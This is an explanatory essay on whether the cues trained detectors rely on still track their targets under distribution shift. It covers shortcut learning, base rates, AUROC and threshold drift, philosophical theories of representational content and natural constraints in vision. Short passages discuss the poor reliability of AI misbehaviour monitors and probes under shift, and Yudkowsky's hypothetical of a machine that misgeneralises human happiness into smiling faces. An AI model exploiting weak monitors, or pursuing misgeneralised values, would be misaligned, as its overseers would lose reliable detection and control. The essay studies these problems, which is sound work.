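# Do the cues a trained detector relies on still track its intended target when conditions change?

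## Detectors, targets, proxies and changed conditions

A detector is a system that takes in some input and gives out a yes, a no or a score about whether a particular thing is present. Smoke alarms, spam filters and programs that read mammograms are all detectors, and so is a bird's alarm response to hawks, though evolution built that one. The target of a detector is whatever its designers want it to respond to: fire, unwanted mail, cancer. (For evolved detectors, which have no designers, it is harder to say what the target is.)

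Every detector has to infer its target from measurable signals, called cues. A smoke alarm detects fire from particles in the air, and a spam filter detects spam from words and addresses. How much information a cue carries about the target depends on the environment, meaning the conditions that generate the detector's inputs. Airborne particles are a more reliable sign of fire in a bedroom than next to a toaster. A detector's proxy is the cue, or combination of cues, that it actually relies on in place of the target.

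Some proxies, which researchers call shortcuts, predict the target in training but fail under conditions that the designers care about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the stock example, an image classifier that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, and the classifier had come to rely on the grass.

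### How a detector acquires a proxy

Engineers seldom write the rule of a modern detector by hand. They collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the detector's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Write x for an input, y for its label and f for the detector. Training then searches for the f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

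the average over n examples of a loss ℓ, which is a number for how wrong a single answer is. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, calls this average the empirical risk. It stands in for the average loss over every input that the environment could produce, which nobody can measure.

The training loss depends only on the detector's answers and the labels, so a cue that accompanies the target through an accident of data collection can lower it just as well as one with a causal tie to the target. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could easily have told the patients from the students, but it would have been nearly useless as a test for the disease, because the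 groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found a similar accident in the 2,000 face images they had been using to evaluate detectors of AI-generated pictures. The real and synthetic halves differed so much in their JPEG compression that the file header alone was enough to separate them.

Training can even favour the wrong rule over the right one, if the wrong rule makes fewer errors on the training data. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, construct a small example in which every point has one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Both features correlate with the class in the training data, but the irrelevant feature's correlation reverses in the test data. One decision rule misclassifies two training points and gets every test point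 right. Another, which relies on the irrelevant feature, fits all the training points but gets every test point wrong.

Developers usually test a detector on collected examples that they held back from training. This catches a detector that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-back examples contain the same accidental patterns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have passed a held-out test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

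### Grass as a sign of cows, in numbers

Suppose a detector answers "cow" when, and only when, a photograph contains grass. Grass appears in 95% of photographs with a cow (the detector's hit rate, or true positive rate) and in 5% of photographs without one (its false positive rate). These figures are invented, but the two rates are calculated the same way for any detector.

Take 10,000 photographs, half of them with cows. The detector raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so an alarm is right 95% of the time. Now take 10,000 photographs of which 1% show cows. Of the 100 cows the detector finds 95, as before. But 5% of the other 9,900 photographs also contain grass, which makes 495 false alarms, and only 95 alarms out of 590, or 16%, are right. Nothing about grass or cows has changed. In general, with hit rate h, false positive rate a and base rate b (the share of inputs in which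 the target is present),

P(target | alarm) = hb / (hb + a(1 − b)).

People are bad at estimating how often a detector's alarms are correct when its target is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians often put the figure at 80%. Most alarms can also be false when language models check scientific papers for made-up references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, put the realistic share of such references at around 2%. At that rate, even the most precise of the independent checkers they compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be right in about 16% of its alarms, although it wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references.

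### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe an environment by a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x | y) · P(y) = P(y | x) · P(x).

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use, and the common kinds each change one factor. In a base-rate shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms don't change. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, so the mix of inputs is different but the correct answer for each input is not. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, as when diagnostic criteria for mental illness are revised and the same patient receives a different label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the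 hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what a model is trained to estimate.

Under the last definition, a change in the base rate can also count as concept shift, because it can change P(y | x). When cows went from 50% of the photographs to 1%, the probability of a cow given grass fell from 95% to 16%. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by defining concept shift according to the direction of causation. Where the input determines the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, concept shift is a change in P(y | x) with P(x) fixed. Where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, it is a change in P(x | y) with the base rate, P(y), fixed. The cow detector falls under the second definition, because a cow in front of the camera is one cause of what appears in the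 picture. Concept shift there means that cows have started to appear with different cues.

Beaches do exactly that. Say that on the coast only 30% of cow photographs contain any grass.

| Environment | Photographs with cows | Grass, given a cow | Grass, given no cow | Cows missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 50% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Cows rare | 1% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 16% |
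| Beaches | 50% | 30% | 5% | 70% | 86% |
| Beaches, cows rare | 1% | 30% | 5% | 70% | 6% |
| Beaches, cows rare, little grass anywhere | 1% | 30% | 1% | 70% | 23% |

When half of the photographs contain cows, moving to the beach multiplies the misses by fourteen but lowers the share of alarms that are correct by only nine percentage points. Someone who checked only the alarms would hardly notice the change. The bottom row is probably the more realistic beach, because photographs taken on sand show little grass, with or without cows. In that row the detector misses most of the cows, yet 23% of its alarms are correct, compared with 16% inland when cows are equally rare.

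The cue can also fail on inputs that lack the target. When Kim and colleagues gave their checkers references to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with an earlier training cutoff, flagged 76% of genuine references, up from 41%. They think such models flag whatever is unfamiliar, and a genuine new paper is as unfamiliar as an invented one. Two Anthropic models with later training data showed no such rise, though that data may have included those papers.

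The kind of shift also depends on how much of the input the detector uses. If it uses the whole photograph, the move to the beach is covariate shift, because the mix of pictures changes but a picture of a cow on sand is still a picture of a cow. The move is not covariate shift for a detector that uses only the grass, because the probability of a cow given that cue also changes. Among photographs without grass, 5% show a cow in the training collection, compared with 42% on the beach (third row of the table). Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves more generally that covariate shift is sure to remain covariate shift when the input is reduced only if the reduced input keeps everything the full input revealed about the target, whereas base-rate shift remains base-rate shift under any reduction.

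Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, define misleading features using P(x | y). A feature is "core" if its distribution given the label is the same in training and in use, and "spurious" if it differs. By this definition, grass is spurious only relative to a pair of environments, the meadow and the beach. Real changes also tend to mix kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming purely covariate or purely base-rate shift is not enough for common tasks. This matters because many theorems about shift assume one or the other.

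### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

So far the cow detector has output only yes or no. Most trained detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose the cow detector gives each photograph a grass score, and the threshold is 50. Scores for photographs with cows follow a bell curve centred on 66.4, and scores for the other photographs follow one centred on 33.6, each with a standard deviation of 10. As before, the detector flags 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the others.

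Lowering the threshold would find more cows but also raise more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, according to *Classification*, a page of Google's machine-learning course. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC for the grass scores is 0.99.

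AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the base rate does not affect it. It stays at 0.99 whether 95% or 16% of the alarms at the chosen threshold are right. It also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose a new camera renders greens more dully and every score drops by 20 points. The order of the photographs does not change, so AUROC is still 0.99, but with the threshold left at 50 the detector now finds only 36% of the cows. If the camera had instead made greens brighter and raised every score by 20 points, the detector would find nearly every cow but also raise an alarm at 64% of the photographs without cows. If only 1% of the photographs contained cows, fewer than two alarms in a hundred would be right. A new threshold would completely correct either fault, but only if someone noticed it.

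A detector's threshold can work poorly on a new hospital scanner even when its AUROC holds up. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set the threshold of a breast-cancer detector on images from one manufacturer's machine, then ran it on images from three others. AUROC held up, but on one of the new machines Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was only 0.295. The researchers then realigned the new scores to match the overall distribution of the old ones, without using any diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. On the other two machines, the index was about 0.6 with or without the correction, though the balance between missed cancers and false alarms had also shifted. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports a comparable drift.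 Thresholds chosen to catch at least 90% of cases in one data set caught anywhere from 74% to 97% across the data sets.

A published AUROC therefore measures how well a detector ranks cases, but anyone acting on an alarm also needs to know how often alarms are right at the threshold in use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that the major validation studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically give AUROC and rarely give how often a "high-risk" flag is right at that threshold.

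### Reliance, here and there

Asking whether the grass detector is any good runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Researchers can test whether a detector relies on a proxy by separating the cues, for example by showing it a cow without grass, then grass without a cow. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep".

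Whether the proxy tracks the target here is a fact about the present environment, so we can settle it by counting labelled photographs, without looking inside the detector.

Counts made in the original environment cannot show whether the proxy would track the target under new conditions, such as on the beach or next year. Finding out requires labelled examples from the new environment, or a reason to think that whatever tied the cue to the target will still hold there.

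High accuracy on held-out examples is evidence about the question of "here", but people often treat it as an answer to all three questions. The opposite mistake is to treat reliance on a proxy as a fault in itself. A smoke alarm always relies on airborne particles as a proxy for fire, which is fine in most bedrooms.

Monitors for systems trained to be safe usually have to work under changed conditions. Developers build them from examples of misbehaviour that they have collected or staged, then depend on them where misbehaviour is rarer and may look different. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors that must predict an unethical action before it happens. When such actions made up 8% of cases, no model both caught at least three quarters of them and was right in at least 70% of its alarms. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), researchers used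 synthetic examples to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise high-stakes conversations. The probes did so badly on one mental health data set that the researchers suggested the probes had not robustly learned the concept of "high-stakes" there.

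## What settles which target a detector has

When the grass detector fails to respond to a cow on a beach, we call that a mistake because its designers wanted it to find cows. As a detector of grass, it has made no mistake. This distinction matters more when nobody chose the target, as with a frog's eye or most of the patterns of activity that form inside a neural network during training. Since about 1980, philosophers have argued over what, if anything, makes such a state a correct or incorrect sign of one thing rather than another. They call what a state stands for its content, which for a detector is roughly its target.

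### Horses, and cows at night

Suppose a state in a brain or a network switches on when a horse is in view. One evening, in poor light, it switches on when a cow is in view. Most people would say that the state means "horse" and has switched on in error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, uses this case to explain why correlations cannot justify that conclusion.

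The training data included horses but no cows at night, so every training example and every answer the detector gave during training fits "horse" and "horse or cow at night" equally well. Correlations from training therefore can't settle which is the target, and adding correlations from later use favors the wrong one. If the detector's state has come on 100 times, for 90 horses and 10 cows at night, then "horse" was true 90% of the time and "horse or cow at night" was true every time. The description that fits best is the one that counts none of these detections as errors. If the detector also mistook a large dog in fog for a horse, the best-fitting description would simply expand to include that case.

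The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces it with a deliberately crude theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the "cat" state, the crude theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person has made no error. A theory of content has to explain error, and it cannot do so unless it rules out the paper.

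Nelson Goodman posed a closely related problem in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", though the two imply different colors for emeralds that miners dig up after the date. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" because its definition contains an "or" and a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need both to define "green".

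Goodman asked which pattern we should extend to new cases, whereas the disjunction problem is about which pattern a state already stands for. Both questions apply to trained detectors, because training produces one way of extending the examples to new cases, and we then want to know whether that extension was a mistake.

### Bacteria that steer by magnets

Fred Dretske tried to account for error by appealing to what a state is for. He began with a strict notion of a natural sign, on which a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold. The regularity can be local. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If manufacturers started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels started ringing them, a ringing bell would no longer indicate this. By this standard,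 grass did not indicate cows even in the training collection, where only 95% of the photographs with grass showed a cow.

A state cannot indicate something that is absent, so indication alone cannot account for error either. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, roughly what selection or learning recruited it to indicate. This allows for error because a thing can fail to perform a function it still has, as when a heart stops pumping blood.

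He tested the idea on bacteria that live in the sea and die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field dips downward, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims down, into mud with little oxygen. In the southern hemisphere the field points upward, so a northern bacterium moved there would still swim north, but up towards the oxygen-rich surface, where it would die. A bar magnet can also misdirect the bacteria in their home hemisphere. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* describes how Moench and Konetzka (1978) placed one beside a jar and drew millions of cells into a small pellet.

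The transplanted bacterium is a natural case of error only if its magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske saw that the history of selection does not settle which function the magnets have. Bacteria survived because their magnets led them to the mud, but the magnets did that by indicating north, so selection favoured indicating both.

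Comparing bacteria from the two hemispheres does not settle whether their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud or a magnetic direction. Northern bacteria seek north and southern bacteria seek south. The magnets in both populations could have the function of indicating mud, but it is equally consistent that northern magnets have the function of indicating north and southern ones south, in each case because that direction led down. A second cue would not settle the question either. If the bacteria could also sense light, their inner state might stand for "oxygen-free mud" or for "magnetic north or dim light".

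Dretske first tried to settle the target by requiring learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearby signs can count as what it detects instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, and the list is then fixed. The requirement also implies that an animal's innate senses can't make errors, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content. Loewer's objection is especially strong for trained detectors, because engineers usually end the learning before they put the detector to use.

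### What the frog snaps at

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond such things are mostly insects, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the target of the frog's eye is insects or anything small, dark and moving.

Ruth Millikan starts from the system that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the prey-catching system. Ancestral systems of this kind spread because they fed frogs, and they fed frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. Millikan calls the presence of food there a "Normal" condition, meaning one that had to hold, however rarely, for the system to do its job in the way that explains its selection. The signal therefore means "frog food", and a signal triggered by a pellet is an error. Delancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*,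 applies the same reasoning to the bacteria. Their magnets helped them by moving them away from oxygen, so the signal means something like "this way is away from the oxygen", and the transplanted bacterium is in error too.

On this account, a signal does not have to be reliable. Mendelovici (2016) notes in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* that failing to flee from danger often harms an animal more than fleeing from nothing, so most of a danger detector's alarms may well be false. Millikan can still count it as a detector of danger because what matters is the occasions on which fleeing helped. Similarly, people regard mammograms as tests for cancer even though most of their alarms are false.

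Millikan's account has difficulty settling how much to include in a signal's content. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it, so critics have asked whether the frog's signal must mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Light also had to bounce off the fly and reach the retina, and it is not clear that Millikan's account excludes these intermediate steps from the content, which was also a problem for Dretske.

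Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to raise another objection to Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account the state means "no snorf here", although a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and could not recognise one. Pietroski suggests that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning, and argues that an animal can represent properties it cannot sense. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could never represent anything as food, since nobody can see that a plant is nourishing.

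Karen Neander thought that the frog's detector represents something small, dark and moving. She argued from the science of vision, which holds that the brain first represents visible surfaces and only then, if at all, what lies behind them. A theory that says the frog's visual system represents food skips the steps that scientists are trying to explain. On Neander's view, the frog's visual system does not misrepresent the pellet, which really is small, dark and moving. It would misrepresent something large and still if damage caused it to give the same signal for that.

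In the terms used for trained detectors, the content Neander assigns is close to the proxy, and the content Millikan assigns is close to the target. The flag experiment shows what the kimu rely on, but Millikan and Pietroski could accept its result and still disagree about what the brain state means. Similar disputes arise over real animals misled by man-made objects.

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that it is a stable position to let each science use whichever description of a detector's target suits it. She thinks that, when challenged, this position tends to turn into either a naturalistic theory of content or one of the views it was meant to replace, such as the denial that there is any content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga judges that after some thirty years of attempts, philosophers have still not satisfactorily answered some of the most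 important objections to naturalistic theories, and singles out indeterminacy.

### Getting it wrong every time

Accounts based on selection also have trouble with a detector that has always been wrong. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation, in which a state occurs under regular conditions but always falsely attributes some property to things. Her main example, from *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), is colour. If physics showed that nothing is really coloured, seeing a tomato as red would be an error that everyone makes under the same conditions. The error would still be useful because it would help us find ripe fruit.

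Millikan's kind of theory allows such errors for a while after the environment changes. Suppose a state helped our ancestors because it occurred when P was present, but P has since disappeared and Q now triggers the state. At first the state misrepresents Q as P. But if responding to Q is useful, selection begins to preserve the state for that reason, and in later generations it correctly represents Q. The error disappears although nothing in the animal's head has changed. Marc Artiga, who defends theories of this kind, agrees that they exclude stable cases of reliable misrepresentation but denies that this is a fault.

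A built detector's intended target can differ from what its training selected. For example, a lie detector for job interviews might be trained on recordings that interviewers have labelled "lying" or "honest". Suppose that the interviewers went entirely by nervousness, without anyone realising it. Judged by what training selected, the detector would be an accurate detector of nervousness, but its buyers would be right to call it a lie detector that doesn't work.

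### When designers and training disagree

For an artefact, we can choose between two standards, what the designers intended and what the training procedure rewarded, which is usually agreement with the labels. These standards conflict whenever a label is wrong. If the people who labelled the cow photographs mistook young buffalo for cows, a detector that classifies a young buffalo as a cow meets the training objective but not the designers' intention, and training would penalise a detector that classified the animal correctly.

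Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, traces the purposes of artefacts back through their makers: gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. Demski also asks whether this history matters, using a philosopher's thought experiment about Swampman, a perfect human who forms by chance in a swamp. If content depends on history, Swampman has no meaningful thoughts, at least at first. Alternatively, we could count a structure as optimised for something when that hypothesis predicts its features well, but then "1+1=2" means something even when drifting gas happens to spell it out. Demski regards the choice as open. The historical option is awkward for anyone who studies trained networks, because two networks with identical weights could have different targets if they came from different training runs, and inspecting the weights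 would not reveal the difference.

Designers' intentions don't fully settle the target either. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticises Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that any system so advanced would easily tell those from real smiles. Yudkowsky answers that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since their pixels differ, and that the hard part is deciding which pictures belong in the same category.

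He supports this with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile". Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways. A million of them leave

2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000),

which is still beyond any practical reckoning. Which sorting the machine adopts depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning procedure to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Which one is correct depends on what people want. And people have not worked out what they want in cases that never came up while they were labelling. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, Yudkowsky writes, could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody then had to consider it.

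The count proves that the labels alone cannot single out the intended category. It does not show that training will probably lead to a bad one, since that depends on the inductive bias, which the count leaves out. Researchers have to test by experiment whether it does, both for classifiers and for agents that may learn the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he says may not be true. The US Army trains a neural network on photographs of forests with and without camouflaged tanks. It classifies photographs held back from training perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

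The tank story is almost certainly folklore. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled suggesting from the audience that a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone had confirmed this. In 1964, two engineers, Kanal and Randall, published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but they reported no such failure, and their group's image processing removed absolute brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, which may have left the rumour unanswered.

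Gwern thinks a modern image network would probably not fail in exactly this way. Engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images, and the networks have a built-in bias towards edges and shapes. But shortcuts of this kind do occur, as with the network that learned the positions of stars and moons.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published the 1992 version and called it a legend, used it to make a philosophical point that does not depend on whether the story is true. When a network gives an unexpected answer, they wrote, we could say that it failed to generalise or, equally well, that it had "all along been acting on a different definition". They concluded that a network would share our sense of which generalisations are appropriate only if it had a good deal in common with the human brain, including its socialisation.

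### Error as failed prediction

Wentworth and Petersen raise the problem for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents. Suppose a network has a pattern of activity for "horse" that sometimes comes on for cows at night because the network has misjudged the picture. A researcher looking for a pattern that is active if and only if a horse is present will not find one, and the true horse pattern will seem to represent a jumble of things. Wentworth suggests that to recognise it, the researcher would have to ask what training optimised the pattern for, as biologists ask what selection favoured the heart for. He says this approach deals with misrepresentation, unlike correlational methods, but he does not necessarily think it is the right one.

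The problem with the bacteria also arises here. If the training pictures included no cows at night, training favoured a pattern that responded only to horses no more than one that responded to horses and also to cows at night. Selection can rule out by-products, such as the sound of the heart beating, but it cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the target that applied to all the same cases during selection.

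A commenter on the dialogue proposed judging a "horse" signal by the predictions the system makes from it, without appealing to purposes. On this view, if the system confidently predicts that a torch will reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the system was objectively wrong. If it gave equal probability to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the signal may have meant "horse or cow at night". The commenter adds that people can be right or wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, even though the difference doesn't particularly affect their survival.

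This gives researchers something to test, and it can separate two readings that fit the training data equally well. But it works only for systems that make further predictions. The cow detector outputs a single score and makes no prediction about how the animal will look from the other side. We would also have to settle what the predictions are about, since a system could be predicting a horse or only horse-like pixels. If it predicts its own next input, it may be predicting only the pixels.

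### What language models represent

Language models are such systems, at least at first. Developers first train them to predict the next word of a text (pre-training), then adjust them with human ratings of their answers (fine-tuning). Petersen points out that a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be performing well by the standard of pre-training.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the test of selection history to these models. It concludes that a pre-trained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. The paper argues that a system can understand things about the world without its states being directed at the world, so it does not infer that the models are incompetent.

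Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that the two stages select for different things but argues that the second can give a model the task of giving true answers. When raters reject an answer because it makes no sense or is false, the answer's meaning helps to cause the change in the model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the raters have the connection to the world in this process, and the model has it only through them. He is replying to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model trained only on text can have states that are about dogs or uranium.

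The disagreement over fine-tuning has the same form as the one over the bacteria. Raters reward statements they believe, and many of those are true, so training favours "true" and "believed by raters" together, just as selection favoured the mud and magnetic north together. For most questions, it makes no difference which of the two a model's internal states follow, but it matters to someone who wants to build a lie detector from those states. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model on statements that the raters get wrong.

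## Natural constraints: why perceptual cues are informative at all

Magnetic north was a usable cue for mud because, in the northern hemisphere, following the magnetic field north also leads down. Every cue depends on a regularity like this. Researchers have worked out these regularities in most detail for vision, where the cues are patterns of light and the targets are the shapes, sizes and distances of objects.

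A retinal image is never enough to determine what produced it. The image is flat, and a coin two centimetres across and one metre away casts the same image as a disc two metres across and a hundred metres away. Egan recounts in *Vision* that the philosopher George Berkeley made this point about distance in 1709, observing that a line running straight out from the eye lands on the retina as a single point, however long it is. Infinitely many arrangements of objects and light could produce any given image, yet people normally see only one, and it is usually right. Working out the scene from the image is called the inverse problem because it reverses the optical process that forms the image.

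Many vision scientists now state the problem in terms of probability. Write s for a scene and i for an image. Bayes' formula gives

P(s | i) = P(i | s) · P(s) / P(i).

The likelihood, P(i | s), is high for every scene that could have produced the image, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Only the prior, P(s), which is how common each scene is, can do that. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi gives the example of shaded discs on a page, which could be bumps lit from above or hollows lit from below. People usually see bumps, but they see hollows if they turn the page upside down. Both interpretations make sense in a world where light mostly comes from overhead.

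The formula shows where facts about the world enter, but not which facts would narrow the possibilities enough. David Marr, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, thought researchers should find those facts before asking how the brain works. He looked for general regularities, now known as natural constraints, that would make a visual problem solvable. The two best-known cases are perceiving depth with two eyes and perceiving shape from movement.

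### Matching the images in two eyes

Because our eyes are a few centimetres apart, a nearby object appears at slightly different positions in their two images. This difference, called disparity, gives the object's distance by trigonometry. The hard part is deciding which spot in one image matches which spot in the other. Bela Julesz showed that people can do this without recognising anything in the images. He made pairs of pictures that each look like random speckle. When each eye sees one picture of the pair, a shape stands out in depth.

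Suppose the left eye sees dots at positions 1, 3, 4 and 8 along a line, and the right eye sees dots at 3, 5, 6 and 10. Any left dot could match any right dot, so there are 16 possible matches, but only four can be correct. In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, Marr and Poggio (1976) used two facts about matter to derive two rules for finding the correct matches.

A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have at most one partner (the uniqueness rule). This leaves 24 ways to pair all four dots. Matter also holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity should change gradually almost everywhere (the continuity rule). Only the pairing that shifts each dot by two places gives every dot the same disparity. Matching the left dot at 3 with the right dot at 3, for example, would give the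 other three dots disparities of 4, 2 and 2 at best, making the surface jagged.

Marr and Poggio built the rules into a network with one cell for each combination of position and disparity. An active cell means that the network has placed a surface there. Each cell inhibits the other cells on its two lines of sight, which enforces uniqueness, and excites its neighbours at the same disparity, which encourages continuity. At every step a cell's new state is

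σ(E − εI + C₀),

where E is the activity of the neighbours, I is the activity along the lines of sight, ε is the strength of inhibition, C₀ is the cell's starting state and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network found the correct surfaces in several of Julesz's kind of picture. These were a favourable test, because the researchers gave it the positions of the dots, and it never had to work out what in a photograph counts as an item to match. They also left open whether the brain works this way.

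Marr and Poggio gave a counterexample to their own uniqueness rule, which allows each point in an image only one depth. When a goldfish is in a bowl, many points in the image receive light from both the glass and the fish, so each of those points has two correct depths. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* points out that the rule depends on surfaces generally being opaque. Marr and Poggio's remedy was to match sharp changes in brightness instead of single points, since each change usually comes from only one source, such as the fish, the bowl or a reflection.

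Continuity does not hold for falling snow, because neighbouring flakes can be at any distance. A smooth lamppost causes a subtler error. Its edges are easy to match, but because the post is round, each eye sees a different line on its surface as the edge. Matching these lines obeys both rules, but the lines are at different places on the post, so the calculated distance is slightly wrong.

### Shape from a few moving points

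Marr's student Shimon Ullman studied how people see the shape of a moving object. In one demonstration, a computer projects dots from the surfaces of two invisible cylinders, one inside the other, onto a flat screen. A single frame looks like randomly scattered dots. When the cylinders turn in opposite directions, viewers immediately see the two cylinders, although countless other three-dimensional movements, such as a swirling snowstorm, would produce the same frames.

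Ullman proved that if an object is rigid, three different views of four points that do not all lie in one plane determine how the points are arranged in space. The one remaining ambiguity is that the arrangement could be mirrored in depth. The theorem applies to views without perspective, like those of a distant object, and assumes that the points have already been matched from one view to the next.

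Counting shows roughly why these numbers suffice. Treat one of the four points as the origin. Each of the other three has three unknown coordinates, which makes nine unknowns. The object has turned by some unknown amount between the first view and each of the others, and a rotation takes three numbers to describe, which adds six. Each view supplies two picture coordinates for each of the three points, so three views supply 18 equations for the 15 unknowns. (A proof also has to show that the equations aren't redundant.)

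With only three points, there are 12 equations and 12 unknowns. Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007) show in *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision* that this already narrows the answer to a finite number of arrangements, typically 64. The fourth point leaves two, the true arrangement and its mirror image. Adding points can't make up for a missing third view. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, they prove that with two views you can always turn one camera and slide the points, however many there are, without changing either image.

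The three surplus equations make it possible to check whether the object was rigid. The positions of four independently moving points will almost never satisfy all 18 equations, and Ullman put the probability that they do at zero. Ullman's scheme in *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion* therefore divides the image into groups of four elements, tests each group for a rigid interpretation, and combines the results.

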